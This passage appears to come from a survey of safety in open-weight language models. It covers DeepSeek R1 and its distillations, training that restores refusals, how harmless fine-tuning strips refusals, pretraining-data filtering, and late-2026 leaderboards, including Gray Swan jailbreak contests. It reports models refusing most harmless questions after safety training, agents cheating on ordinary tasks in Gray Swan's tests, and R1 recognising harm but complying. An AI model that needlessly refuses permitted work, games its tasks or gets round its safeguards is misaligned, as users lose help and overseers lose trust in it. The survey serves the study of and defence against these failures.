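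| Model | Unsafe replies | Refusals | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% |

DeepSeek describes R1's own safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for the plain questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe replies nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. OpenAI's external safeguards may have improved GPT-4o's results. DeepSeek's filter reduced R1's rate of unsafe replies to jailbreaks from 85.9% in the downloadable model to 4.3% in the hosted service.

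R1 was less safe than V3 on these questions, but not on every test. On AirBench, a broad test based on company policies and government regulations, Zhou and colleagues found that R1 replied safely 51.6% of the time and V3 38.8%. On HarmBench, DeepSeek gave R1 without the filter a safety score of 35.0 when the reasoning was judged along with the answer, and 58.0 when only the answer was judged. V3 scored 67.0, so R1's reasoning accounts for much of the gap between the two models. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score partly to requests for copyrighted song lyrics. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and describes R1's weaknesses as unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training.

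### Copying R1's reasoning into Qwen and Llama

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller reasoning models by training Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It used only SFT, so these models did not go through the reinforcement learning that rewarded R1 for safe answers.

Unlike RLHF, SFT has no penalty for drifting from a reference model, so nothing in the loss preserves a model's earlier behaviour. An assistant may also have learned to refuse in its first few words, but after distillation it begins every reply with reasoning in R1's style. Refusals can therefore weaken even if the distillation data contains nothing harmful.

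Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with the distillation based on it. The first four rows of the table give the share of safe results, and the last gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that a model fully answered.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 distillation of Llama | o3-mini (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9% | 46.0% | 70.1% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 80.9% |
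| Requests to run harmful code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 95.4% |
| Phishing a simulated victim | 4.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Harmless questions answered | 96.8% | 94.8% | 92.8% |

Distillation made Llama less safe on all four tests for harm, most of all when it could run code, and didn't make it more willing to answer harmless questions. The distilled model was also slightly more skilled at manipulation in the phishing test, averaging 1.96 on a five-point scale, up from 1.61. OpenAI's o3-mini was much safer, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model unsafe. However, o3-mini refused more harmless questions than the other models.

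Results in Chinese are more mixed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared all six distillations with Instruct models of the same family and size. On multiple-choice questions about risky content, accuracy fell in four pairs and rose in two. The largest fall was from 91.6% to 81.9% for Qwen2.5 14B, and the largest rise was from 69.2% to 76.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that Llama benefited from the Chinese text in DeepSeek's data. When the models had to answer risky questions themselves, the harm rate rose from 0% to 1.3% for Qwen2.5 14B but fell from 6.9% to 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

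This comparison treats the Instruct models as the starting points, but according to *DeepSeek-R1*, only the 70-billion-parameter distillation started from one. The other five started from base models, so their low scores may reflect a lack of safety training rather than a loss of safety. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by using the 70-billion-parameter model.

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop with adversarial prompts, from a safety score of 80% for instruction-tuned models to 20% for distilled reasoning models. They also found that reasoning models made by SFT on reasoning traces refused 83% of short, ordinary moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned versions, and produced more than twice as much toxic text under a neutral prompt. Models that had drifted further from the original, as measured by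 the quantity that RLHF penalises, often did worse on such tests.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distilled models still produced harmful replies when they were trained only on R1's safe answers. A safe answer can follow reasoning that fails to identify the danger, leaves open whether to help, or includes harmful details, and SFT trains the model to reproduce that reasoning along with the answer.

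### RealSafe-R1: adding 15,000 refusals

R1 often identifies a danger in a request but complies anyway. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which R1 considered the ethics of hiding a large event from the police and then explained how to do it. The researchers concluded that R1 could recognise harmful requests but hadn't learned clearly enough how to respond to them.

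They gave R1 harmful prompts with an instruction to look for risks while reasoning and refuse if there were obvious ones. They kept only clear refusals, which left 10,000 examples for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They had also considered giving R1 detailed policies, as in deliberative alignment, but R1's reasoning sometimes placed a harmful request in a less restricted category.

The researchers then used SFT to train five of DeepSeek's distillations on the 15,000 examples. Each cell gives the score before and after this training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a model complied with plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT. MATH-500 tests mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

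| Model | Harm score | Harmful XSTest requests fully answered | Harmless XSTest requests fully refused | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 52.5% → 9.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 86.3% → 86.4% | 12.1% → 10.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 54.5% → 1.5% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 93.7% → 94.9% | 34.3% → 30.7% |
| Llama 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 66.0% → 10.5% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 91.3% → 91.7% | 33.1% → 30.1% |
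| Qwen 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 68.5% → 9.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 94.9% → 95.9% | 51.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 69.0% → 15.5% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 95.9% → 95.7% | 53.0% → 52.4% |

Harmful compliance fell sharply in every model but remained considerable for harmful prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The 32B model fully answered 31.8% of these prompts, down from 49.8%.

The 7B model went from refusing one in twelve harmless questions to refusing almost nine in ten, which makes it useless for anything that sounds alarming. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the change on harmless requests a slight increase in refusals, which understates it. The obvious cause is the training set, which contained only harmful prompts. The instruction to R1 also suggested words like "sorry", which encouraged stock apologies. The larger models were affected much less, perhaps because they were better at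 telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of the 7B RealSafe model into the original distillation and tested the result on prompts that only the RealSafe model had refused. Copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, restored refusals on 19 of 30 harmful prompts but also on 11 of 30 harmless ones. Copying the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, restored refusals on 5 of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Useful and needless refusals in this model therefore depend largely on the same parameters, so removing only the needless ones would be difficult. A second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such side effect on harmless prompts, but the researchers had only five to test.

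### Safety reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B

Qwen3-4B can answer directly or reason first. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to make both modes safer with Qwen3Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team trained Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and compared two rewards.

The simpler reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The other, called the hybrid reward, also used a helpfulness score h from a separate model:

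$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

An unsafe reply gets at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, however helpful the other model rates them. The highest reward usually goes to a safe reply that isn't a refusal, such as advice on recognising scam emails. Safe-completions has a similar aim, but the hybrid reward penalises even a clear, well-explained refusal.

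The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Two judge models, the larger Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, scored safety. AIME25 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Mode and training | Safe (Qwen3-235B / WildGuard) | Refusals | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before | 47.5% / 64.7% | 12.9% | 19.1% | 26.4% | 41.7% |
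| Direct, safety reward only | 99.7% / 100.0% | 96.6% | 19.5% | 25.8% | 42.0% |
| Direct, hybrid reward | 86.5% / 98.1% | 5.3% | 18.2% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Reasoning, before | 43.8% / 59.0% | 6.5% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 55.9% |
| Reasoning, safety reward only | 99.7% / 100.0% | 95.2% | 66.3% | 46.7% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning, hybrid reward | 83.4% / 97.4% | 6.2% | 63.5% | 47.5% | 51.2% |

The model learned to refuse nearly everything when trained with the safety reward alone. The hybrid reward made it much safer without making it refuse more often than before. Its success rate in reasoning mode on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, also rose from 13.7% to 16.6%.

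The model's measured safety after training depends on the judge. WildGuard classified fewer than 3% of its replies in reasoning mode as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified about 17% as unsafe. The training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the model may do worse on other harmful requests. The team doesn't report refusals separately for harmful and harmless prompts, so the table doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless ones.

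### Does safety training cost reasoning ability?

Some researchers think safety training makes reasoning models worse at reasoning. According to Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, ordinary safety datasets cause a noticeable loss because their short, direct refusals don't match the long reasoning these models produce. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, saw an extreme case when they used reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone. The reward quickly levelled off, replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. Refusing takes little reasoning, so the training did not reward the model for reasoning at length.

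Training with the hybrid reward may also have weakened Qwen3-4B's reasoning. In reasoning mode, its GPQA score fell by 4.7 points and its AIME25 score by 2.1. The AIME25 drop means little, because one problem in a 30-problem competition is worth 3.3 points. The GPQA drop is harder to dismiss, but it may come from the helpfulness reward, since training with the safety reward alone lowered the score by only 2.8 points. The model trained with the safety reward alone refused 95% of the test prompts and still did as well in mathematics as the original model.

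RealSafe-R1 reports that safety training preserved reasoning, but its results support this less clearly than it suggests. The average over five general tests rose in four of the five models. However, that average includes TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which every model improved by 3 to 8 points. Without it, the average fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points in four of the five models. The programming score fell in all five. These losses are small, but they make it very unlikely that safety training left the models' other abilities intact.

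Training on both safety and reasoning seems to help. Zhang, Lei and colleagues retrained R1 and its six distillations on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with reasoning tasks. The refusal rate on risky questions rose by 18 points, and they report no significant loss in mathematics, science or programming. However, the models that Neuwinger and colleagues retrained became clearly worse at mathematics, though the safety examples may not have been the only cause.

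Kim, Tajwar and colleagues prevented the collapse in their own experiment by adding ordinary requests, and harmless ones that look harmful, to the training prompts. They rewarded safety on the harmful prompts and helpfulness on the rest. Their model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, reasoned longest about ambiguous requests. It balanced safety against needless refusals better than models trained on the same prompts with SFT or DPO.

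## Llama-2-7B-Chat after further fine-tuning by users

People who download a model often fine-tune it, usually for an ordinary purpose such as answering customers' questions or helping with homework. Their training examples contain nothing harmful, so they have little reason to expect the model's refusals to change.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that tuning on everyday instructions can weaken refusals. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained for safety with SFT, RLHF and context distillation, and tuned it on two sets of such instructions, Alpaca and Dolly. They used the recommended settings and one pass through each dataset. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

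Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% (1 request) to 16.1% (53 requests) after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and from 0.6% (2 requests) to 12.1% (40 requests) after fine-tuning on Dolly. The share for OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Both models lost the most safety in the same few areas, including malware and fraud, so a tuned model is more likely to help with requests like the scam email.

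Llama-2-7B-Chat may have gained nothing from the fine-tuning that made it less safe. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* repeated the Alpaca experiment and found that the model's score for following instructions didn't improve. Alpaca is a convenient test, but few people would have a good reason to fine-tune an existing assistant on it.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's refusals on purpose.

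### How much the result depends on the setup

The size of the loss is hard to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on equal numbers of examples from Alpaca and Dolly, without any safety data. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then counted how many of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench each version fulfilled.

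Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations, though the paper gives the starting rates only in charts. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model helped with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, a difference of about 40 requests due to chance alone. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased Llama's average compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral's. When the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose far less, so the new content seems to do more damage than training itself.

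The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions. If the researchers used those, they measured how base models lose the refusals they already have, which is only indirect evidence about refusals that come from chat tuning.

A follow-up from the same Canadian institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), did use chat versions. The team tuned four Llama and Qwen models on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. Harmful answers usually increased during the first one or two passes through the training data and then declined. By the fifth pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before tuning, Qwen3-4B was safer, and only Llama 3.2 1B was less safe on average.

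This looks more reassuring than the earlier result, but the two studies mostly measured different things. Fraser and colleagues counted compliance, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful. For the small Llama model tuned on Alpaca, compliance rose between the first and fifth pass while answers labelled harmful fell. The choice of test matters too. After tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests.

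Some tuned models also began giving meaningless answers. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B often answered a harmful request with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, but much of that increase probably reflects these answers rather than real help with harmful requests.

The training method can matter even more. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca both by updating all the parameters and by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

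| Further tuning on Alpaca | Harmful answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all parameters | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The 75.4% figure after only 100 harmless examples is alarming, but the same training also lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 14 points. With 5,000 examples, that score fell nearly to the level of guessing. A careful user would notice that much damage and choose gentler settings. However, general damage can't fully explain the loss of safety, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost fewer than 5 points on MMLU while its harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The LoRA result with 5,000 examples is perhaps the most worrying for ordinary users, because the model still seems to work well.

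### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed that refusals are fragile because safety tuning mainly changes the first few words of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is the product of two parts:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_{\le k} \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

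The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first k tokens multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Safety tuning can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The training data provides little incentive to lower the second, because people don't write example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it also rarely produces a harmful opening that reinforcement learning could penalise.

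Several findings support this. Llama-2-7B-Chat started its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, without any training. The chat and base models' probabilities at each position in a harmful answer also differed by far the most in the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that SFT and DPO both tend to leave later tokens close to the base model.

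On this account, a dataset like Alpaca is a problem because its answers start by helping. Training makes such openings more likely in general, and after a helpful opening there is little left to stop a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by protecting the first five tokens during further tuning. They replaced the usual SFT loss with

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

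π_chat is the original chat model, and β_t sets how strongly training holds the token at position t to that model's probabilities. The function σ is the same as in DPO. Suppose tuning has made a token 7.4 times as probable as it was under the original model, so that the inner logarithm is 2. The gradient raising that token's probability is then about 4% as large as in ordinary SFT if β_t is 2, and about 90% as large if β_t is 0.1. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

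The table shows the share of answers that were harmful after tuning on three ordinary tasks. Before this tuning, the share was 1.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.8% for Google's Gemma 1.1 7B.

| Task | Llama, ordinary SFT | Llama, first tokens protected | Gemma, ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

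Protecting five tokens preserved most of Llama's refusals, and the model still learned the first two tasks almost as well. The protection lowered its accuracy in mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%.

### What the explanation leaves out

Gemma is the best evidence that shallow refusals don't fully explain why fine-tuning weakens safety. As with Llama-2-7B-Chat, its refusals began with a stock phrase, and its chat version differed from the base model mainly in the first few tokens. Yet ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected its safety. Shallow refusals may therefore make it possible for a model to lose its safety during fine-tuning without making that likely.

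Safety tuning can also affect more than the opening of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that presents the training examples in stages made unsafe text less likely well beyond the opening. Between tokens 20 and 100, its effect was 2.7 times as strong as that of standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal that an answer is harmful grows stronger as the answer goes on, although the signal is clear only at the special tokens that mark the assistant's turn. The signal is therefore still present deep into a harmful answer, even if ordinary safety tuning doesn't make the model act on it.

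Guo and colleagues traced where refusal fails inside the network. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the signal for refusing still built up through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations at the start of the answer into the tuned model restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. *DataShield* (2026) similarly concludes that such tuning leaves the model's perception of harm intact but makes it more compliant in general. These findings fit the "first few words" explanation and add detail to it, because a general tendency to comply would have its greatest effect where the model chooses between helping and refusing.

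*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other proposed causes related to the parameters and the data, including that safety depends on a small share of the parameters and that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. Any of these could help explain the difference between Llama and Gemma, but no experiment has shown which one does.

### How users can keep refusals while tuning

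The simplest remedy is to mix safety data into the new training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset when they tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. With 500 examples, the rate of harmful answers was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. Using 1,000 examples did not lower the rate further. The rate was still more than three times the 5.5% measured before tuning.

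The same dataset worked much better in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, which tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. Adding the safety examples reduced the rate of harmful answers from 11.0% to 0.25%. But these requests resembled the safety examples, and the data protected the model much less against kinds of request it didn't cover. On harmful requests written like mathematics word problems, the rate fell only from 22% to 14%, compared with 4% before any further tuning.

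The chat template offers another remedy. The researchers found that including a safety instruction in the system message during both tuning and use was the worst of the four options, although it seems sensible.

| Safety instruction during tuning | Safety instruction in use | Harmful answers | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
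| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Adding the instruction only after tuning kept the model almost as safe as before but lowered its mathematics score by about 3 points. The model may have stayed safe because it is tuning with the instruction that teaches it to respond to the instruction by simply helping. The approach also worked on the word problems, where the harmful rate was 5% without any safety data. It suits a school or business that controls the system message, but not someone who passes the tuned model on to others.

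Some methods change the update itself. SafeLoRA compares the parameters of a model's base and chat versions to find the directions in which safety tuning moved them, and adjusts a LoRA update to fit those directions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and found that SafeLoRA reduced its harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they tuned it on science questions, however, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate than ordinary LoRA (69.9% against 74.1%) and gave more harmful answers (6.7% against 3.6%).

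Users can also restore a model's safety after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues reduced harmful answers to 0% with 10 safety examples when the model had been tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and used 50 when it had been tuned on 5,000. This supports the idea that the ability to refuse had survived. But their tests for side effects covered knowledge and reading, and didn't check whether the model still answered harmless requests that sound alarming. RealSafe-R1 showed how easily training on refusals alone can cause needless ones.

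None of these remedies is reliable enough to replace testing. Users who fine-tune a model should test it before and after on both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, and read some of the answers. The harmful requests should include kinds that the safety data doesn't cover.

### Filtering the pretraining data instead

If later training can undo refusals this easily, developers might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed documents on the topic from the pretraining data, using a list of key terms and, in some versions, also a classifier, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for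 training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The filtered models contained little knowledge of the removed topic and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, with 300 million tokens of text. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. A determined person could train for longer, but would need suitable text. The researchers point out that a fairly harmless dataset and test on such topics cost more than $200,000 to make.

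Filtering pretraining data protects much less against behaviour that doesn't depend on rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of the *Safety Pretraining* models, whose developers had filtered harmful text more broadly, and found that they didn't consistently resist further tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that models learn specialised scientific facts from a small set of documents, whereas toxicity or compliance with harmful requests can emerge from almost any text. A model may also need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it, which was part of Meta's reasoning for leaving toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data.

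Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. They read the evidence as showing that filtering out whole domains of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, but filtering for toxicity, refusals or narrow scientific topics does not. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, so the details of the filter probably matter. Cybersecurity remains unsolved because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. They add that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it take substantial resources.

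Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtered models answered questions on the removed topic well when the prompt included a relevant scientific abstract. Models that also had a post-training safeguard, which disrupts the internal processing of harmful text, still resisted answering. Both safeguards failed when the researchers combined this test with further training.

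Tuning has no substitute as a defense against most everyday misuse. Writing a scam email requires only fluent, persuasive prose and a rough idea of how banks address their customers. A developer can't filter these skills out of the training data without also leaving the model unable to write a bank's genuine letters. The model therefore has to learn to refuse, and anyone who tunes it later has to check that it still does.

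## How much open models differ in late 2026

The open models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they help with harmful requests, even before users tune them further. In one test from 3 December, the most compliant of 15 models helped about twelve times as often as the least compliant. Several organisations released results within a few days of each other, but their tests count different things, so a model's rank can depend on the test.

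### Plain requests no longer separate the best models

HarmBench, one of the best-known safety tests, uses plainly harmful requests. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks, now marks the test as saturated, which normally means that so many models score near the maximum that the scores no longer tell them apart. The results come from HELM Safety, a leaderboard that Kaiyom and colleagues started with 24 models and that now covers 81.

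HELM Safety uses HarmBench's 400 requests unaltered, whereas the original test also disguised them using 16 attack methods, so the saturation mark applies to the easier version. AIMS also marks *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest*, two other tests from the leaderboard, as saturated. *SimpleSafetyTests* has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm, and *XSTest* also checks for needless refusals.

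A saturated test can still expose a weak model, as HarmBench did with Llama 3.3 70B in Neuwinger and colleagues' comparison, but it can't rank models that all refuse nearly everything on it. The newer tests are harder because they give the model tools, disguise the requests, or let thousands of people try to get past its refusals.

### Arena: harmful requests to models with tools

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became known for ranking models by users' blind votes. Its first safety ranking covers agents, models that can use tools to carry out a task. An agent might write a scam email to pensioners, collect their addresses and send it, while a chatbot can only write it.

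凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site iFeng, describes how Arena tested 15 open models as agents. From 180,000 real conversations between people and AI models, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. It gave each model every request five times, in a sandbox with no internet connection or access to real accounts. Other models then judged whether the agent had helped.

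On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 8.4%. M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest at 44.2%. With 735 requests, the sampling error is only a few percentage points, even if the five runs of each request count as one, so the order of these three models is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests Arena picked.

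If one success in five tries is enough to count, the average rises from 15% to 28.8%, and MiniMax's rate rises from 44.2% to 68.3%. These figures also show how consistent the refusals are. If MiniMax's model had the same 44.2% chance of helping with every request, it would have helped at least once with

$$1 - (1 - 0.442)^5 \approx 95\%$$

of them. The actual figure was 68.3%, so it refused or failed to help with almost a third of the requests all five times. Across all 15 models, when a model helped with a request at all, it did so in about half of its five tries (15 divided by 28.8). On those requests, a refusal is close to a coin toss, and someone with a private copy can toss the coin as often as they like.

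The models helped with 18.9% of the scam requests and 11.6% of the cyberattack requests. Scam requests are perhaps harder to recognise because writing a scam takes the same skills as honest business writing, while the wording of a request to break into a computer often makes its purpose clear.

The agent's first move was much more strongly associated with the outcome. Agents that started by using a tool gave harmful help in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for agents that started by writing text. If every run belongs to one of these two groups, about half of the runs started with a tool, and those runs accounted for more than 90% of the harmful help.

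In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after acting at least once. How much this matters depends on the action. Opening a file to understand a request does no harm, but a refusal comes too late if the model has already sent the requested email. A test that checks only the final message would count both cases as safe.

Arena calls the ranking a preview. Nobody replied to the agents during the test, so the ranking doesn't show how they would behave if a user argued with them. It also leaves out hosted commercial models, which Arena plans to test next, so it can't show whether open models are less safe than closed ones. Because all 735 requests are harmful, a model that refused everything would come first.

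### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A second test, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, deals with that last problem by including harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on 1 December. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests of the same type that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. If R is the first share, A the second and w the weight on refusals, an ordinary weighted average would be

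$$S = wR + (1 - w)A$$

The weight given to refusals can decide which model scores higher. Suppose the two invented models from earlier respond to every harmful request with either a refusal or harmful help. Heron refuses 98% of the harmful requests and answers 55% of the harmless ones, while Wren refuses 92% and answers 97%. If refusals get two thirds of the weight, Heron scores about 84 and Wren about 94. Heron overtakes Wren only if refusals get more than seven eighths of the weight. With the two-thirds weight, a model that refuses everything would score 67, which is below both models but still higher than it deserves.

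The index combines Artificial Analysis's versions of four public tests with a fifth test of its own, which uses common adversarial techniques. One public test, FORTRESS, covers national security and public safety. According to Scale Labs, it pairs every adversarial prompt with a similar harmless one and gives the judge models a separate scoring guide for each prompt. Another public test, OR-Bench, includes some harmful prompts among its supposedly harmless ones, according to Neuwinger and colleagues. Unless Artificial Analysis has fixed this in its version, the index penalises models for some correct refusals.

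Artificial Analysis tests each model as a motivated misuser could reach it. It runs open models on its own machines without any safety classifiers, and tests closed models through their developers' services. This is a fair way to compare the risk to the public, but less fair for comparing tuning, because a hosted model's score can include the effect of filters, which was very large in DeepSeek's tests of R1. Between two open models, a difference in the index should reflect only built-in safety.

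For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as those involving child safety or weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse to write a scam email.

### Gray Swan: thousands of people trying to break a model

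The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which it pays members of the public to look for ways around models' safeguards. The models are anonymous, so testers can't target the ones with a bad reputation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results of these contests and of the company's own tests. The company keeps its own test material private so that developers can't train on it.

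In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages. Each message counted as one attempt, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open Nemotron family, was the easiest of the 24 ranked models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%.

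The Gray Swan and Arena tests differ too much to show whether Nemotron, at 11.4%, is safer than the average model Arena tested, which helped in 15% of runs. Arena used requests from ordinary conversations and gave the models tools, while Gray Swan's participants were trying to defeat a model and could keep changing their approach. A rate per message also understates the risk from someone persistent, who may need only one success.

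*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models fared worst on a new tracker, apparently this one. The November contest results match that, at least at the bottom of the ranking. But closed models also differ widely from each other. In Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. These scores suggest that keeping a model's weights private doesn't by itself make the model behave well, though they measure cheating rather than refusal of harmful requests.

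### Differences that come from chance

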